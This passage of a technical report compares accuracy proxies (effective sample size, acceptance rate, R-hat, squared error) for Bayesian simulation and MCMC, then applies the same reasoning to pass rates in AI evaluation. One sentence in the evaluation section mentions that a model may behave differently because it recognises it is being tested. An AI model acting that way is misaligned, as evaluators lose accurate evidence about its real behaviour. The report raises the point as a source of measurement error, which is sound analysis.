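Huggins and colleagues also prove that the KL divergence stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of the parameter's scale. In the outbreak example, the divergence depends only on the two probabilities, so it would be the same if a slow outbreak needed 7 beds instead of 70, but the error in the expected number of beds would nearly double. Bounds on that error have to combine a divergence with information about scale, and they derive bounds that do this.

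For some models, a small KL divergence is enough to limit the error in posterior estimates. *Convergence of Sparse Variational Inference in Gaussian Processes Regression* (2020) studies a method that fits smooth curves to data using a simplified posterior. For this method, a sufficiently small KL divergence limits the error in the posterior mean and variance at each point of the curve.

### The two-hypothesis example in full

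Forrow and Baker compare the recommendations based on these scores for the case behind the outbreak example. They measure precision (1/MSE) relative to an even split of the simulations. They call this baseline rejection sampling, although ordinary rejection sampling would choose the values at random and have a slightly higher error. The other columns in the table are added here, calculated from their formulas for 1,000 simulations.

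| What the user aims for | Share of runs on fast | Values kept | ESS | MSE for beds | Relative precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest MSE | 26% | 115 | 100 | 2.5 | 1.23 |
| Inverse binomial sampling | 14% | 86 | 57 | 2.8 | 1.11 |
| Even split (baseline) | 50% | 175 | 175 | 3.1 | 1 |
| Lowest error in unnormalised posterior | 68% | 219 | 205 | 4.6 | 0.68 |
| Highest ESS | 71% | 228 | 206 | 5.1 | 0.62 |
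| Posterior proportions | 86% | 264 | 175 | 10.0 | 0.31 |
| Highest acceptance rate | 100% | 300 | 300 | 100 | 0 |

From the second row down, schemes that keep more values have larger errors. A user who maximised the ESS would raise it by 18% over the even split but lose 38% of the precision.

The last row's squared error is 100 however many simulations the officials run, so its precision relative to the baseline falls to zero as N grows. Its ESS is still the highest in the table, because all 300 values kept are fast outbreaks with equal weights. The 206 in the "highest ESS" row is the maximum for schemes that simulate both hypotheses often enough to estimate both likelihoods. ESS depends only on the weights of the draws in the sample, so it doesn't show that a hypothesis is missing.

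A user who minimises the error in the unnormalised posterior puts the most effort into the fast outbreak, where the match-or-miss result varies most. But an error in the slow outbreak's likelihood causes a larger error in the final answer, because it also changes the total used to normalise the posterior, and the slow outbreak is much further from the average number of beds.

Three of these rows would agree for a different f. If f is the indicator of a 50% credible interval, |f − μ| is 0.5 everywhere and drops out of the optimal allocation, which then also minimises the error in the unnormalised posterior. If matches are also rare under every parameter value, the same allocation maximises the ESS. The outbreak example is far from meeting either condition, because the distances from the average are 10 and 60 beds and the match probability is as high as 0.3.

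Inverse binomial sampling is the only published strategy that Forrow and Baker found to beat the baseline here. van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020), in *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling*, developed it for a different purpose, estimating the log-likelihood without bias. For each observation, the user runs the simulator until its output matches the observation, then calculates the estimate from the number of runs. A match with probability p takes 1/p runs on average, so the slow outbreak gets six times as many simulations as the fast one. The slow outbreak should get more, but the optimal ratio is only about three to one.

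Inverse binomial sampling did badly on a larger problem. Forrow and Baker tested a parameter with 101 possible values between −5 and 5, a uniform prior and a likelihood of exp(−θ²/2). At the outermost values a match takes about 270,000 runs on average, so the method uses nearly all its runs on values with almost no posterior probability. Its errors were orders of magnitude higher than those of any other method. Minimising the error in the unnormalised posterior, which did badly in the outbreak example, was close to optimal here for estimating the posterior probabilities. The precision figures from the two-hypothesis case therefore show that the proxies can fail, but they can't be used to rank the methods in general.

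### A hard problem or an inefficient algorithm

Forrow and Baker argue that a standard objection to rejection sampling, that it rejects too many simulations, confuses two questions. The first is whether the same algorithm has lower error on datasets where its acceptance rate is higher. The second is whether, on the same dataset, the algorithm with the higher acceptance rate has lower error.

For rejection sampling, the answer to the first question is yes, as long as the posterior variance of f is similar for both datasets. Suppose the officials had recorded the first week's results in more detail, so that an exact match was ten times rarer under either hypothesis. The likelihoods would be 0.03 and 0.005, but the posterior would not change. Rejection sampling would keep 17 or 18 values out of 1,000 instead of 175, and its MSE would be ten times as high. The officials could correctly conclude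 from the low acceptance rate that they needed more simulations.

The choice of algorithm depends on the second question, and judging by acceptance rate in the table above gives the wrong answer to it. Acceptance rate can mislead even under favourable conditions. If f is the indicator of a 50% credible interval and matches are rare, drawing from the prior and drawing from the posterior have the same variance, about 1/(4NZ), where Z is the overall probability of a match under the prior. Drawing from the posterior keeps more values but is no more accurate. So although a low acceptance rate shows that a problem is hard, the algorithm may still be efficient.

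### Continuous parameters

The same disagreements appear in Forrow and Baker's examples with continuous parameters. In the first, the parameter has a uniform prior between −40 and 60 and a likelihood of exp(−|θ|), and the target is the posterior mean, which is almost exactly zero. They compared four ways of drawing the parameter values, with 1,000 trials of each. Maximising the ESS gave a lower error than drawing from either the prior or the posterior, so the ESS was a useful guide in that comparison. But drawing from a distribution tailored to f gave about half the MSE of maximising the ESS, even though its ESS was about four times lower.

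The same example shows that a proxy can look good by chance. Under Forrow and Baker's variance formula, drawing from the posterior should have an MSE more than 400 times that of drawing from the prior. Most of this error comes from rare events in which a value far from zero matches the data and receives a very large weight. A short run usually contains no such value, so its weights look even and its ESS is high. In the trials, posterior sampling did relatively worse on both ESS and MSE as the number of simulations increased, probably because more of the trials included one of these values.

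The second example is a choice between two models with equal prior probability, where the second model has an extra parameter that doesn't improve its best fit. The posterior probability of the first model is about 0.9. Maximising the ESS assigns 93% of the simulations to that model, while a distribution designed to estimate its probability assigns it 58%. That distribution had an ESS about 20% lower but an MSE about five times lower. As with the outbreak, the less likely hypothesis needed more simulations than maximising the ESS would give it.

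Sequential Monte Carlo is a more realistic test because many researchers use it. It works in rounds, drawing new values near those kept in the previous round and tightening the tolerance each time. On a problem with two parameters and about 34,000 simulations, one version had an ESS 60 times that of rejection sampling. Its precision was 40 times higher for the posterior means but only 15 times higher for the variances and covariance, even when judged against the posterior for the same tolerance. Comparing ESS identified the better algorithm here but overstated its advantage.

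The effective sample size (ESS) was much less reliable for comparing runs with different tolerances, because it does not measure the bias that a loose tolerance causes. With a tolerance of 1, rejection sampling kept only 11 values. Those values still gave a better estimate of the true posterior's variances and covariance than sequential Monte Carlo did with a tolerance of 2 and an ESS of about 2,500.

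In the example where smoothing the likelihood across neighbouring values improved the estimate, it also made the choice of simulations matter very little. The quantity of interest is the probability that a parameter between 0 and 1 is below 0.5. With the usual weighted average, maximising the ESS did no better than rejection sampling, and the design with the lowest error divided the range into small intervals and sampled from each. With the smoothed estimate, known as a kernel estimate, the other sampling schemes came close to that design, including those that had done badly before. Neither the acceptance rate nor the ESS could have revealed this improvement, because both depend only on the simulations and the weights, which were the same for the two estimates.

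## The case for scores that need neither a target nor the true answer

We can see the effective sample size fail in the outbreak example only because the example is small enough to solve by hand. A user with a real epidemic model doesn't have the true posterior. Forrow and Baker concede that the clearest advantage of the weight-based effective sample size is that it is easy to compute without the posterior or the function f. Defenders of generic scores can add that software has to serve people with many different questions, most of whom don't need the extra accuracy that a better score would provide.

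Their case is strongest for Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of algorithms for models whose likelihood a computer can calculate. An MCMC algorithm moves through the possible parameter values one step at a time, so each draw depends on the one before. The simplest version, random-walk Metropolis, repeats three steps:

1. Propose a random move from the current value x to a nearby value y.
2. Divide the posterior density at y by the density at x. The unknown total that normalises the posterior cancels.
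3. Move to y if the ratio is at least 1. Otherwise move with probability equal to the ratio, and record x again if the move fails.

In the long run the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, so the average of f along the chain approaches the posterior expectation of f. Successive draws are correlated, so a finite run gives less information than the same number of independent draws would. The early draws also depend on where the chain started, which biases the average, so users discard them as warm-up.

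### Checks that use only the run itself

For a Markov chain, the ESS is a ratio of variances:

ESS = posterior variance of f / variance of the chain's average of f ≈ N / (1 + 2 Σ ρₛ)

Here N is the number of draws and ρₛ is the correlation between values of f that are s steps apart. This formula differs from the weight-based one used in likelihood-free work, which would always return N because the draws in a chain have equal weights. Software can estimate the correlations from the run. Dividing the posterior standard deviation of f by √ESS then gives the standard error of the average without requiring the true answer.

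The ESS describes a chain that has already settled into its long-run behaviour, so it leaves out the bias from the starting point. To look for that bias, users run several chains from different starting points and compute a statistic called R-hat:

R-hat = √((N − 1)/N + B/W)

B is the variance of the chains' averages, W is the average variance within a chain, and N is now the number of draws per chain. If the chains agree, R-hat is close to 1, and a common rule is to accept values below 1.01.

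A statistic built from variances can be used to check for bias. In *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?*, Margossian and Gelman (2023) explain that part of the variance between chains comes from their different starting points. In a simple model where the starting distribution and the target are both normal, this part and the squared bias both shrink in proportion to e^(−2t), where t is the running time. Once the chains no longer depend on where they started, the bias has usually gone too. The check fails if every chain settles around the same peak of the posterior and misses another one, because the chains then give similar but wrong answers.

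Margossian and Gelman accept that expected squared error is what ultimately matters, but they focus on variance because users can estimate it from a run, whereas no good estimator of the bias exists. Their disagreement with Forrow and Baker is therefore about what a user can measure.

### Building problems with known answers

Developers who lack the true answer to one problem can test their algorithms on others where the answer is known. *posteriordb* (Magnusson, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a public database of models and datasets for this purpose. Some entries include reference draws that stand in for the true posterior. Each set must contain at least 10,000 roughly independent draws, with R-hat below 1.01 for every parameter. When a model is hard to sample in its usual form, a mathematically equivalent version can sometimes supply the draws.

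Only 46 of the database's 147 posteriors have reference draws. Most of these references come from an existing MCMC algorithm that passed the usual diagnostics, so the tests with known answers over-represent problems that this algorithm already handles. The references also contain errors. With 10,000 draws, the standard error of a posterior mean is 1% of the posterior standard deviation, and we can't use the references to measure errors much smaller than that.

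A ranking from such a database may not carry over to a new problem. Magnusson and colleagues describe a comparison of fast approximation methods on 20 of the posteriors. On eight of them, mean-field ADVI's median Wasserstein distance from the reference was more than twice that of Pathfinder, a newer method. On one model with several peaks, ADVI's median distance was less than a tenth of Pathfinder's.

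Users can also test an algorithm on data simulated from their own model. *Assessment and adjustment of approximate inference algorithms* (Yu, Nott and colleagues, 2019) uses the fact that posterior means, averaged over all the datasets the model might produce, must equal the prior mean. In the outbreak example, the prior mean is 105 beds. The observed test results have a probability of 0.175 and give a posterior mean of 130 beds. The other possible results give 99.7 beds on average, so the overall average is 0.175 × 130 + 0.825 × 99.7 = 105. An algorithm whose posterior means average to anything else must be wrong.

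Passing doesn't prove that an algorithm is accurate, since one that ignored the data and always answered 105 would also pass. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend using only simulated datasets that resemble the observed one. This makes the test more relevant, but it still gives an average over datasets rather than the error on the user's own dataset.

### One run, many questions

Languages for stating Bayesian models and fitting them automatically have attracted hundreds of thousands of users, according to Magnusson and colleagues. A developer can't know which averages all these users will want. Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka (2017), in *AIDE*, object that checking the expectations of selected functions leaves parts of the distribution untested and requires a new choice of functions for each model. They instead estimate a symmetric version of the KL divergence between an algorithm's output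 and that of a trusted "gold-standard" algorithm. In one test, a sampler missed one of the posterior's two peaks. The estimated divergence exposed the problem, although a standard heuristic suggested that the sampler had nearly converged.

This method doesn't require choosing f, but it still requires something close to the true answer. Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka also say it isn't yet practical for measuring the accuracy of MCMC.

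The Markov chain ESS doesn't require the answer, but it does depend on f. Suppose the target is a standard normal distribution and each draw has a correlation of −0.5 with the one before, so the chain tends to jump from one side of the mean to the other. Deviations on opposite sides cancel in the average, so 1,000 draws estimate the mean as accurately as 3,000 independent draws. Squaring the values removes the signs, so the squares have a correlation of +0.25, and the same 1,000 draws estimate the variance only as accurately as 600 independent draws. Margossian and Gelman therefore advise users to check the ESS for every quantity of interest.

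Developers can do something similar with error. Bob Carpenter, in the blog post *Evaluating MCMC samplers*, rescales every parameter to have a posterior standard deviation of 1 and reports the root mean squared error across all of them. Carpenter prefers this to reporting the lowest ESS of any parameter, which is hard to estimate in large models and ignores the other parameters. Magnusson and colleagues recommend testing the squares of parameters as well as their means, because an algorithm can estimate the means well and the squares poorly. A fixed list of functions won't suit everyone, but users can see which functions were tested.

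Users can go wrong when they substitute the ESS of one quantity for that of another, as an example from evolutionary biology shows. Biologists use MCMC to infer family trees of species, and many judge a run by the ESS of the log-posterior density, a single number recorded at each step. In *How Trustworthy Is Your Tree?*, Magee, Karcher and colleagues (2024) tested whether this ESS and several ESS measures designed for trees match the actual error. They turned the results of earlier analyses of nine real datasets into fixed probability distributions over trees, so they knew the right answer. They then ran 100 chains at each of five lengths. For each chain, they calculated the ESS and drew that many independent trees from the known distribution. If an ESS measure is right, estimates from the independent trees should vary as much as estimates from the chains.

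The log-posterior ESS often greatly overstated how precisely a run had estimated the probability that a group of species belongs together. The best tree-specific measures were about as accurate for these probabilities as the ordinary ESS is for the mean of a normal distribution, but only when their values were at least 500. A popular program warns users only about values below 200.

Even an accurate ESS doesn't show that separate chains agree. Magee and colleagues cite a survey of thousands of datasets in which 97% of analyses had a tree ESS of at least 200, but only 37% met the usual standard for agreement between chains.

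### Gelman's objection

The statistician Andrew Gelman, one of the inventors of R-hat, doubts that most users want a precise posterior expectation. In the blog post *Markov chain Monte Carlo standard errors*, he distinguishes between estimating a parameter and estimating its posterior mean. If the inference for a parameter is 3.5 ± 1.2, there is no point in knowing that the posterior mean is 3.538. More simulation would give a more precise estimate of the mean but would hardly change the 1.2, which measures the uncertainty about the parameter that remains given the data.

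The arithmetic is simple. Let σ be the posterior standard deviation and suppose the user estimates the parameter by the average of S independent draws. The parameter's own uncertainty contributes σ² to the expected squared error, and the simulation contributes σ²/S. The total uncertainty is therefore

√(σ² + σ²/S) = σ × √(1 + 1/S)

With S = 100 draws, the factor is √1.01, or about 1.005, so the uncertainty is only 0.5% larger than it would be with infinitely many draws. In the outbreak example, σ is 24.5 beds, and using 100 draws raises the total uncertainty to 24.6 beds.

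This seriously challenges the comparisons in the outbreak example. With 1,000 simulations, drawing from the posterior gives an MSE of 10.6 and the best fixed split gives 2.5, a fourfold difference. But after adding the posterior variance of 600 to each, the total standard deviations are 24.7 and 24.5 beds, and no official would plan differently because of that.

Margossian and Gelman give a real example, an influenza outbreak at a British boarding school. In five runs of 4,000 draws each, the estimated median recovery time was always 1.85 days. In five runs of 40 draws, with an ESS of about 20, it ranged from 1.79 to 1.86 days. Medical staff only needed to know that recovery takes about two days, so 40 draws would have been enough. But nobody could have confirmed this from the short runs, because their R-hat values ranged from 0.95 to 1.22. Margossian and Gelman cite a recommendation to aim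 for an ESS of at least 100 to make the diagnostics reliable, so checking an answer can take more computation than getting it.

The formula assumes that the draws come from the right posterior. If the algorithm has a bias b, the total becomes √(σ² + σ²/S + b²), and more draws don't reduce b. The formula also assumes that the user wants the parameter rather than an expectation. Suppose the town will close its schools if the probability of a fast outbreak is above 0.85. The true posterior probability is 0.857, but with 100 draws its standard error is 0.035, far too large to tell whether the probability is above 0.85. For an event with a probability of 1%, the standard error from 100 draws is about one percentage point, as large as the probability itself.

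Gelman recognises that some fields, such as physics, do need precise expectations. In another post, *A centipede many times over*, he attributes his disagreement with the statistician Charles Geyer partly to the different problems they work on. Geyer works on large models in genetics.

For users who want the parameter, the objection implies a tolerance for the MSE, but the MSE is still the score to use. One hundred independent draws give an MSE of 1% of the posterior variance, which is 6 for the outbreak. Under the approximate formulas, the best split reaches that level with about 420 simulations, while drawing from the posterior takes about 1,770. If each simulation takes an hour, the choice of algorithm matters a great deal, though a user with enough computing time would get an adequate answer from either.

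### Tuning by acceptance rate

In random-walk Metropolis, the acceptance rate is the share of proposed moves that are accepted. Very small moves are almost always accepted but barely change the chain's position, while very large ones are nearly always rejected. Users therefore aim for an intermediate value derived from theory instead of maximising the acceptance rate.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the generalizability of the optimal 0.234 acceptance rate in random-walk Metropolis*, trace it to a 1997 proof by Roberts, Gelman and Gilks. The proof covers targets made of many independent, identically distributed parameters. Let the proposed move in each of d dimensions have standard deviation ℓ/√d. As d grows, the path of any one parameter approaches a continuous random process whose speed depends on ℓ. If the parameters are standard normal, then

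acceptance rate = 2Φ(−ℓ/2) and speed = ℓ² × acceptance rate

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The speed is highest at ℓ ≈ 2.38, where the acceptance rate is 0.234. At ℓ = 1 the chain accepts 62% of moves but runs at less than half the maximum speed. At ℓ = 5 it accepts about 1% and runs at about a quarter of the maximum.

This result is the best theoretical support for a score that leaves out f. In the limit, changing ℓ only speeds up or slows down the same process, so the same setting is best by all the usual measures of efficiency. The proxy therefore leads to the right choice whatever the user wants to know.

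Li and colleagues tested the rule in lower dimensions. For one target built from gamma distributions, the best acceptance rate was 0.304 with two parameters and settled at around 0.21 with more than ten. Missing the best rate slightly reduced efficiency only a little. The rule has exceptions, such as targets with discontinuous densities, for which the best rate is about 0.135.

Li and colleagues measured efficiency by the average squared distance the chain moves per step, which is itself a proxy. For a stationary chain, maximising this distance minimises the correlation between neighbouring draws. But the distance measures local movement, so a chain that never leaves one peak of a posterior can still score well.

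The ideal acceptance rate also depends on the algorithm. Chok (2026) finds in *From Continuous Dynamics to Practical Gradient-Based Samplers* that rates of 90% or more often work well for a sampler that uses the slope of the posterior and carries momentum from one step to the next. A 90% rate would indicate bad tuning in random-walk Metropolis, so comparing the two algorithms by acceptance rate would be meaningless.

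### Samplers that accept every move

Some recent samplers leave out the accept-reject step. Many MCMC algorithms approximate a continuous motion that would sample the posterior exactly, but a computer has to break the motion into steps of size h, which introduces an error. Accepting or rejecting each move corrects this error but wastes the rejected moves. Without the correction, the chain converges to a slightly wrong distribution.

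Chok works this out for the unadjusted Langevin algorithm on a standard normal target. Each new draw is (1 − h) times the old one plus random noise with variance 2h. Successive draws have a correlation of 1 − h, and the chain's long-run variance is 1/(1 − h/2) instead of 1. At h = 1 the draws are independent, but their variance is twice what it should be. The table gives the approximate error, calculated from these formulas, in two posterior expectations, the mean of x and the mean of x², whose true values are 0 and 1.

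| Step size h | ESS for x², 1,000 draws | Bias for x² | MSE for x, 1,000 draws | MSE for x², 1,000 draws | MSE for x², 100,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51 | 0.03 | 0.040 | 0.042 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 105 | 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.003 |
| 0.2 | 220 | 0.11 | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 1.008 | 1.000 |

The ESS is highest at h = 1, the best of the four settings for estimating the mean, because the errors on either side cancel. But the same setting gives a very poor estimate of the variance. R-hat would not detect this problem, because all the chains converge to the same wrong distribution. The best step size for the variance also depends on the budget, since a longer run reduces the noise but not the bias.

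An unadjusted sampler can still be the better choice. Chok recommends considering one when the bias does too little harm to justify the extra computation of correcting it, as in very large models. In *Delocalization of bias in unadjusted Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and underdamped Langevin*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove that if the variables in a large model interact weakly or sparsely, the number of steps needed to control the bias for any K of them grows roughly with √K and only logarithmically with the size of the whole model. Someone interested in a few variables may therefore do well without the correction, even if the distribution as a whole is noticeably wrong.

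In practice, researchers try to keep the bias smaller than the noise. *Benchmarking field-level cosmological inference from galaxy redshift surveys* (2025) describes an unadjusted sampler with a step size small enough that most of the error is random simulation error. In *Metropolis Adjusted Microcanonical Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, Robnik, Cohn-Gordon and Seljak (2025) consider that sampler's bias hard to control in general, so they add an accept-reject step to remove it. They compare their version with NUTS, the standard algorithm in much Bayesian software, by counting how many times each calculates the slope of the posterior before its squared error falls to 0.01. By this count, the new sampler was two to seven times faster. For a quantity scaled to have a variance of 1, 100 independent draws would give a squared error of 0.01, so the test stops at about the accuracy that Gelman considers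 sufficient.

### Monitoring a run and ranking algorithms

Users of Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian inference, debated these scores in a forum thread, *How to compare different algorithms for Bayesian inference in terms of speed*. One participant argued that anyone who knows the true expectation should report the squared error and has no reason to report the ESS, which leaves out bias. Another replied that the ESS was still worth reporting, because such tests show how it behaves when nobody knows the answer. Both can be right, since squared error ranks the algorithms, and comparing it with the ESS shows how far users can trust the ESS when monitoring their own runs.

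The objection that nobody knows the true posterior is about monitoring a run. A user deciding whether to stop needs R-hat, the ESS and a rough idea of the required precision, and the MSE score cannot replace them. Forrow and Baker estimate the MSE from the simulations themselves, but their estimate can mislead in the same cases as R-hat and the ESS.

Ranking algorithms is a different task, because a developer can choose test problems with known answers. As a participant in the Stan thread pointed out, the developer still has to compare an algorithm's output with the posterior expectation given the simulated data, not with the parameter value that generated the data. For example, three draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 might average −1, and an accurate algorithm's answer should reflect those draws.

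Computation per effective draw remains a reasonable basis for ranking samplers when they have all converged to the right posterior and the ESS is for the quantity the user wants. *A comparison of Markov Chain Monte Carlo algorithms for Bayesian inference* (2026) uses it on a heat-conduction problem, where NUTS needed 80 to 180 model evaluations per step and had no advantage once the comparison accounted for these evaluations. With unadjusted samplers or different tolerances, such a ranking can put the most biased method first.

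The remaining disagreements about ranking are over which functions to test and how much accuracy is enough. In a comment on Carpenter's post, Gelman suggests comparing the time each algorithm takes to reach a given accuracy, which is compatible with scoring by MSE once someone has chosen the functions and the threshold. Carpenter adds that the ESS values implied by NUTS's errors vary tenfold between runs, even on mildly difficult problems. A fair ranking therefore requires many runs of each algorithm, whereas a user monitoring an analysis usually has only one.

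## The case for pass rates in AI evaluation

A developer deciding whether to release an AI model is in a similar position to someone monitoring a single MCMC run. The developer doesn't yet know the failure rate after release, but can get a pass rate before deciding.

### Practical advantages

Pass rates are also cheap to collect. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes grading by code as fast, cheap and objective. For example, a program can check whether a model has added an entry to a database. Developers still check automatic graders against expert judgment, but experts are too slow and expensive to regrade a model after every change.

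Grading open-ended answers takes more judgment than a simple program can supply, so evaluators often use another AI model, called a judge. Building *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a test with 101 research tasks and 2,593 grading criteria, took more than 2,800 hours of human work. An AI judge can now apply those criteria to any new system.

A developer can rerun the same test items to see whether a change has damaged a model. El Filali and Bedar give the example of a model that loses 20 points on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, after an update to its training data. The developer can tell that something went wrong without knowing how MMLU scores relate to real use.

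Fixed items also make models from different companies comparable. A low pass rate may reflect hard items rather than a weak model, much as a low acceptance rate may reflect a hard problem rather than an inefficient algorithm. This ambiguity matters less when every model is tested on the same items. Regulators also want comparable evidence. El Filali and Bedar note that the EU's AI Act requires some developers to evaluate their models with standardised protocols but gives little guidance on what these should contain.

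### Pass-or-fail grading

A pass rate requires a yes-or-no verdict on each item. El Filali and Bedar argue that this makes graders more consistent than a five-point scale does, where one grader's 3 may be another's 4. Sharma and colleagues compared AI judges with nine human experts on 303 research reports. They measured agreement with macro F1, which averages over the possible verdicts and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The score was between 0.53 and 0.57 with three verdicts (satisfied, partially satisfied and not satisfied), and rose to between 0.72 and 0.76 when they counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". The three systems they tested ranked in the same order either way.

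Some of this gain is automatic, because merging two verdicts can remove disagreements but never create them. *JudgeSense* (2026) estimates the size of this effect in a related setting, where an AI judge gives inconsistent ratings when someone rewords its instructions. Reducing five-point coherence ratings to "high" or "low" removed 59% of the inconsistency.

Merging grades into pass or fail also discards information. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests AI judges, let them give half marks when they were unsure. Converting the half marks to passes or fails credited hesitant judges with correct verdicts they hadn't given, and the new ranking of judges bore no relation to the old one. Both *AgentJudgeBench* and *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (2026) recommend keeping finer grades where they exist. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also cites studies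 in which human raters tended to be more consistent on finer scales than on binary ones. So the main case for yes-or-no grading is that it is simple and makes agreement easier to reach, though graders who agree can still be wrong.

### Comparing models and certifying them

A defender of pass rates can concede that they estimate performance in use poorly and still argue that they rank models well. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States about their use of benchmarks, which are shared tests with a fixed scoring rule. All of them used benchmarks to compare models. Academic researchers generally accepted a higher score as evidence of progress, and one said that a paper that doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. People working on products and policy were more cautious, and one software developer said they had "never seen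 someone launch or not launch" based on a benchmark.

Low scores affected decisions more than high ones did. A very bad result could end a project, but a good one didn't guarantee release. This may be because tests are usually tidier than real use, so a model that fails the test will probably fail in use too, but one that passes may still fail later. The interviews can't show how common each attitude is, because the sample was small and the researchers recruited partly through their professional networks.

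In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo draws on these interviews to argue that a benchmark can be a good compass, showing developers whether they are making progress, without being a certificate that a model is ready for use. A benchmark only has to rank models correctly to serve as a compass, but the scores themselves must also be accurate for it to serve as a certificate.

Models often keep the same ranking on new test data even when their scores change. Koyejo's main evidence for this is an experiment by Recht and colleagues, who rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, by collecting new images in the same way as the originals. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe similar results with other image collections. They conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are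 better, but not about how often a model will misclassify images in general.

Changing the grader can have the same effect. In *ARE-bench* (2026), a test of AI research agents, two AI judges gave the same verdict on 93% of 9,874 checklist items. One judge passed 82% of the items and the other 88%, but the models' ranking barely changed. *CoMPASS* (2026) measures how far chatbots reinforce users' one-sided emotional attachment to them. When a second judge rescored the conversations, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.98, but the ratio of the highest score to the lowest fell from 7.1 to 2.4.

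But Koyejo warns that if some developers train their models for a test more than others do, the ranking itself becomes distorted.

Mistakes in the two uses also harm different people. A developer who misreads an evaluation used to guide development usually wastes a training run, while wrongly certifying a system harms users who had no part in the test. Koyejo points out that a company that distrusts a benchmark can run a small pilot before committing itself. A regulator often can't, and needs evidence in advance that is comparable across companies and hard to game. Pass rates are comparable across companies, but a regulator deciding whether a system is safe enough also needs their absolute level to be accurate.

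### Predicting one benchmark from others

BenchPress, a method for predicting benchmark scores, provides good evidence that pass rates aren't mostly noise. If they were, they would be useless even as a rough guide. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) developed the method in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* because evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 2,604 of the 11,172 cells (23.3%) in the model-by-benchmark matrix.

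BenchPress predicts the rest with the formula

predicted score = overall average + model adjustment + benchmark adjustment + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂

The two adjustments account for some models being stronger and some benchmarks being easier. The numbers a₁ and a₂ represent a model's particular strengths, and b₁ and b₂ represent how much those strengths count toward a benchmark's score. The formula is called rank-2 because it uses two products, a₁b₁ and a₂b₂. For percentage scores, BenchPress applies the formula on a transformed scale that spreads out values near 0% and 100%, then converts the result back to a percentage.

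To test the method, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the remaining data. The median error was 4.6 percentage points. When two models' true scores on a benchmark were at least five points apart, BenchPress put them in the right order 92% of the time. In a stricter test on 27 models, it used only data from earlier releases and five of the new model's own scores. The median error was 4.8 points, although this figure includes the five known scores, which were counted as having zero error.

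Most of the pattern comes from general capability, since a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others. A developer can therefore save money by running a few benchmarks and accurately predicting the scores on the rest.

However, all 133 columns contain benchmark results, and none contains a failure rate after release. The matrix would be the same whether customers' questions were as easy as the test questions or far harder. So would the median error of 4.6 points, because it measures how well some benchmark scores predict another. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes convergent validity, which is agreement between measures of the same thing, from predictive validity, which is the ability to predict later outcomes. BenchPress provides evidence only of convergent validity.

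Benchmarks can also agree because they share a flaw. If developers train heavily on exam-style questions, scores may rise on every exam-style benchmark whether or not the models become more useful. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that their method will accurately predict the scores of a badly built benchmark. To learn about outcomes, someone would have to add a column of failure rates measured after release and check whether the other columns predict it.

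### When a pass rate equals the target quantity

Each proxy for the error of an inference algorithm has a limiting regime, and so does a pass rate. The derivation below is original to this report.

Divide the tasks into types, numbered by i, and define six quantities for each type:

- uᵢ is its share of real use.
- tᵢ is its share of the test items.
- cᵢ is the cost of a failure, divided by the average cost of a failure across real use.
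- sᵢ is the rate at which the model succeeds in real use.
- s′ᵢ is the rate at which it succeeds under test.
- gᵢ is the rate at which the grader passes its answers under test.

The target quantity is a cost-weighted average over real use, while the pass rate is an unweighted average over test items:

target = Σ uᵢ cᵢ sᵢ

pass rate = Σ tᵢ gᵢ

If the target is 0.9, the model's failures do 10% of the harm they would do if it failed every time. The gap (the pass rate minus the target) is the sum of four parts.

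| Part of the gap | Formula | When it is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | Σ tᵢ(gᵢ − s′ᵢ) | Wrong passes and wrong fails balance |
| Behaviour that changes under test | Σ tᵢ(s′ᵢ − sᵢ) | The model succeeds equally often in tests and in use |
| Task mix | Σ (tᵢ − uᵢ)sᵢ | The test has the same mix as real use, or the model does equally well on every type |
| Stakes | Σ uᵢ(1 − cᵢ)sᵢ | Cost and success are uncorrelated across real use |

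Adding the four formulas cancels everything except the pass rate and the target, so the split is exact. Taking the steps in another order would change the sizes of the parts but not their total. A limited number of items also adds sampling noise.

The pass rate equals the target if all four parts are zero or if they cancel. Evaluators can't count on cancellation, because a strict grader might offset an easy set of tasks for one model but not for the next.

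The grader part can be sizeable even when the grader is accurate. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested 60 versions of an AI judge on answers to 600 difficult exam questions. The judges could see the correct answers, and their verdicts were right 96.5% of the time on average. That figure may be too high, because for most questions the study took near-unanimous agreement among the judges as the truth. Using a different model as the judge changed the share of errors that were wrong passes, rather than wrong fails, by up to 56 percentage points. At an error rate of 3.5%, a change that large would move the pass rate by about four points without any change in accuracy.

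A model can behave differently under test because it recognises the test, or for more mundane reasons. El Filali and Bedar describe software that silently cuts off the end of a long prompt, so the model never sees the question. If this happens during the test but not in use, the model's pass rate will be lower than its success rate in use.

The stakes part is the covariance between success and the harm a failure would do, with its sign reversed. It resembles the covariance that the effective sample size leaves out, and it makes the pass rate too high when a model fails most often where failure does the most harm. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of WeatherBench, a benchmark for weather forecasts. Its default measures often penalize errors on storms and other rare, high-impact events too lightly, so a forecaster can score well despite forecasting those events badly.

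Comparing two models is less demanding than certifying one. For models A and B,
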